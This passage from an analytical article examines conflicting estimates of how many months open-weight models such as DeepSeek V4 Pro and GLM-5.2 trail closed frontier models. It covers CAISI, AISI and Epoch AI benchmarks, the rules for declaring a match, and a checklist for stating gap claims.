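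Held-out questions probably explain only part of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* found that public benchmarks understated the gap by almost a factor of two, while CAISI's figure for the gap is four times what it takes DeepSeek's to be. The choice of subjects also matters, since V4 Pro did badly even on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is a public test.

The ECI result is close to CAISI's, although the ECI uses a different set of tests and hardly any of them cover cybersecurity. In Epoch AI's September data, GPT-5 was also the first closed model to reach V4 Pro's score, 8.5 months earlier. V4 Pro is 5.7 ECI points below Opus 4.6.

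The Artificial Analysis index differs from both on which model is better. V4 Pro's first match on that index is Claude Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.6 came out twelve days before Sonnet 4.6, so it must have scored below V4 Pro or been missing from the data. On CAISI's scale, Opus 4.6 is 199 points above V4 Pro, which means about three times the odds of completing a given task. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, warns that a single distance like this hides which capabilities the models have. An index that gives little weight to unfamiliar puzzles and long cyber tasks leaves out much of what separated these two models.

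### The match rule and the test conditions

The choice of rule for declaring a match can change the measured lag by three months. V4 Pro has an ECI of 149.2, just below GPT-5's 150.0, so by first match it had caught up only with the frontier of early August 2025. Under the 5 per cent rule that Epoch AI uses for its averages, V4 Pro would probably also count as level with GPT-5 Pro (150.3), which led until Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November. Counted from that date, the lag would be about 5 months. Even by first match, the margin of error on V4 Pro's score allows a lag of anywhere from 5 to 10 months.

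Test conditions seem to matter less here. CAISI ran V4 Pro at maximum reasoning effort, the setting DeepSeek used for its own headline results. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 narrow cyber tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. When it raised the limit to 50 million tokens per task and used its full set of 96 tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

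AISI's two kinds of cyber test give different lags. On the narrow tasks, V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, but in the simulated network attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had never led on cyber. AISI's headline range of 4 to 7 months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks cyber skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

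AISI's token limits don't account for differences in token price. At advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so an attacker could try V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run. None of the lags in the table takes this into account.

### Objections to CAISI's report

CAISI says it committed to its tests in advance and did not select them by their results. Committing in advance guards against selective reporting, but the suite could still favor one side from the start. A dated public list of the tests, posted before DeepSeek released the model, would let outsiders confirm the commitment.

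Criticism of secret tests is fair because outsiders can't check them for faulty tasks. This is a small problem for ARC-AGI-2, since the ARC Prize Foundation owns the questions and can run the same comparison. PortBench is CAISI's own test, and as of May CAISI had not published a full description of it. But PortBench can't account for most of the result, because V4 Pro's average gap to Opus 4.6 is still 6.6 points without it.

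CAISI also has a national interest in the result. It is part of the US Commerce Department, and its parent agency, NIST, published an earlier CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek models with a statement that the department "will ensure continued U.S. leadership in AI". A finding that Chinese models are far behind would suit that aim. CAISI could also benefit from finding a small gap, because an agency that studies foreign AI looks more necessary if Chinese models are close behind.

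Agreement from outside evaluators is the best answer to a charge of bias. Data from Epoch AI, which is not a government body, also match V4 Pro with GPT-5. CAISI and Britain's AISI each tested GLM-5.2 on their own cyber tasks, and both matched it with Opus 4.6. CAISI also reported, in DeepSeek's favor, that V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, a US model of similar ability, on five of seven tests.

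That agreement has a weakness, because CAISI and Epoch AI both rely on item response theory. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard tools were built for human exams, which have many test-takers and few questions. AI benchmarks have few models and many questions, and the models' abilities may be close together. CAISI's scale, with 35 models, fits that description. If the method were at fault, both bodies could share the error. But the plain averages, which don't depend on the method, also put V4 Pro behind Opus 4.6.

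A technical fault is harder to exclude. CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented servers and checked the set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond. This check would catch a gross error, but GPQA-Diamond is multiple-choice, while two of the three tests on which V4 Pro fell behind require long work with tools, where a fault could go unnoticed.

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, describe CAISI's result as a gap that widens over time. The widening is less certain than the eight-month lag for V4 Pro, because CAISI's chart shows ability in points, not months, and AISI found that the cyber lag in months had shrunk since 2025.

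### GLM-5.2 and the direction of the trend

Z.ai wrote that GLM-5.2 performed roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding benchmarks at similar token use, which would put it between three weeks and two months behind Anthropic's models. The Decoder reported that GLM-5.2 trailed the Opus models by only a few percentage points on hours-long coding tasks. But when CAISI tested the models on PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Opus 4.6, already more than four months old, scored 60 per cent. Z.ai's claim may be accurate for the tests it used, but it doesn't hold for all programming.

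On overall ability, CAISI's estimate of 6.1 months and the ECI's of 6.9 are effectively the same result. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, while first match on the ECI gives Gemini 3 Pro. Those two models are 0.2 ECI points apart, and the 23 days between their releases account for the whole difference between the estimates.

CAISI changed its test suite between its assessments of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, so the fall in its figure from 8 months to 6 doesn't necessarily mean that the lag shrank between April and June. The July assessment dropped abstract reasoning, V4 Pro's worst domain, and added ExploitBench. On the seven tests that CAISI ran in full on both models, their scores are within about two points of each other.

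The other yardsticks also differ on the direction of change. AISI's estimate of the lag on narrow cyber tasks fell from 5 months to 4, while yaroslavvb's estimate rose from 2.2 to 3.4. On the ECI, the lag fell from 8.5 months to 6.9, but V4 Pro was not the best open-weight model in April. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scored 151.0 and was 5.0 months behind, so the lag at release for the best available open-weight model grew from 5.0 months to 6.9. The margins of error are too wide to firmly establish either a rise or a fall.

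### Apertus and BLOOM

Nobody has published a lag for either public model, so both lags have to be calculated from the models' release scores. Apertus has no ECI, but its MMLU score suggests an ECI of about 121. GPT-4, from March 2023, is the first closed model in Epoch AI's data at or above that level, so Apertus was 30 months behind.

The lag would be 30 months for any inferred score from 119 to 126, because GPT-4 was far ahead of every earlier model in the data. If Apertus's score should be just above GPT-4's, the match would be Claude 3 Opus and the lag would be 18 months. The data begin in 2023, so the lag would be longer if an earlier closed model had reached Apertus's level.

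The date method for training compute also gives 30 months for Apertus, because GPT-4 is the match there too. GPT-4 was such a large step on most yardsticks that any model somewhat below it gets the same date, so the agreement is weaker support for the 30-month figure than it looks.

BLOOM's lag is 12 months on HumanEval and 26 on English tests because closed models improved at different times in different subjects. The shorter lag doesn't mean BLOOM was better at code than at English.

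The date method puts BLOOM 9 or 10 months behind the frontier on compute, compared with 26 months on English tests. The compute lag is so short only because BLOOM used slightly more compute than GPT-3.

### What a gap claim must state

Most of the disagreements above would be easy to trace if every estimate stated the following:

1. **The version and setting of the model.** In August DeepSeek released a new build, V4 Pro 0813, with an ECI of 155.2, six points above the April preview. It was 6.2 months behind at its own release. According to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, a July build of the smaller V4 Flash scored 50 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 44 for the April V4 Pro.
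2. **The tests**, with their weights, who chose them and when, and which of them are held-out.
3. **The test conditions**, including who ran each model, on whose servers, and with what harness, budget and number of attempts.
4. **The comparison model and its score**, and the pool it comes from, such as all closed models or only US ones.
5. **The dates** for both models, and the version of any index. V4 Pro 0813 missed matching GPT-5.2 Pro, and a lag of 8.0 months, by a tenth of an ECI point, which a routine update of the index could reverse.
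6. **The rule for a match**, for example a higher score, a similar one, or one that is not significantly lower.
7. **The kind of lag**, whether at release, today, or averaged over a period.
8. **The margin of error in months.**

CAISI's claim that V4 Pro "lags behind the frontier by about 8 months" does well on this list. CAISI names the tests and their weights, the reasoning level, the servers, the agent software and the token budgets. It also says that the pool consists of publicly released US models and that GPT-5 is the comparison model.

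The claim falls short in three ways. GPT-5 is missing from the table of results, so a reader has to find its score on the chart. CAISI says V4 Pro "performs similarly" to GPT-5 without saying how close two models must be to count as similar. It gives a margin of error for V4 Pro's ability (28 points either way) but none for the lag.

The missing margin of error can be estimated from how fast the frontier rose. GPT-5.5 scores 460 points above V4 Pro and came out 8.5 months after GPT-5. If GPT-5 is level with V4 Pro, the frontier rose about 54 points a month, so a margin of 28 points equals roughly two weeks. This margin covers only chance variation in the scores. Changing the tests or the match rule can move the lag by months.

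A checkable version of the claim would be that the April 2026 preview of DeepSeek V4 Pro, at maximum reasoning effort, scored about 800 on CAISI's scale, based on nine tests fixed in advance, two of them held-out. It would also include a specific number of points within which that score matches the score of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released 8.5 months earlier.
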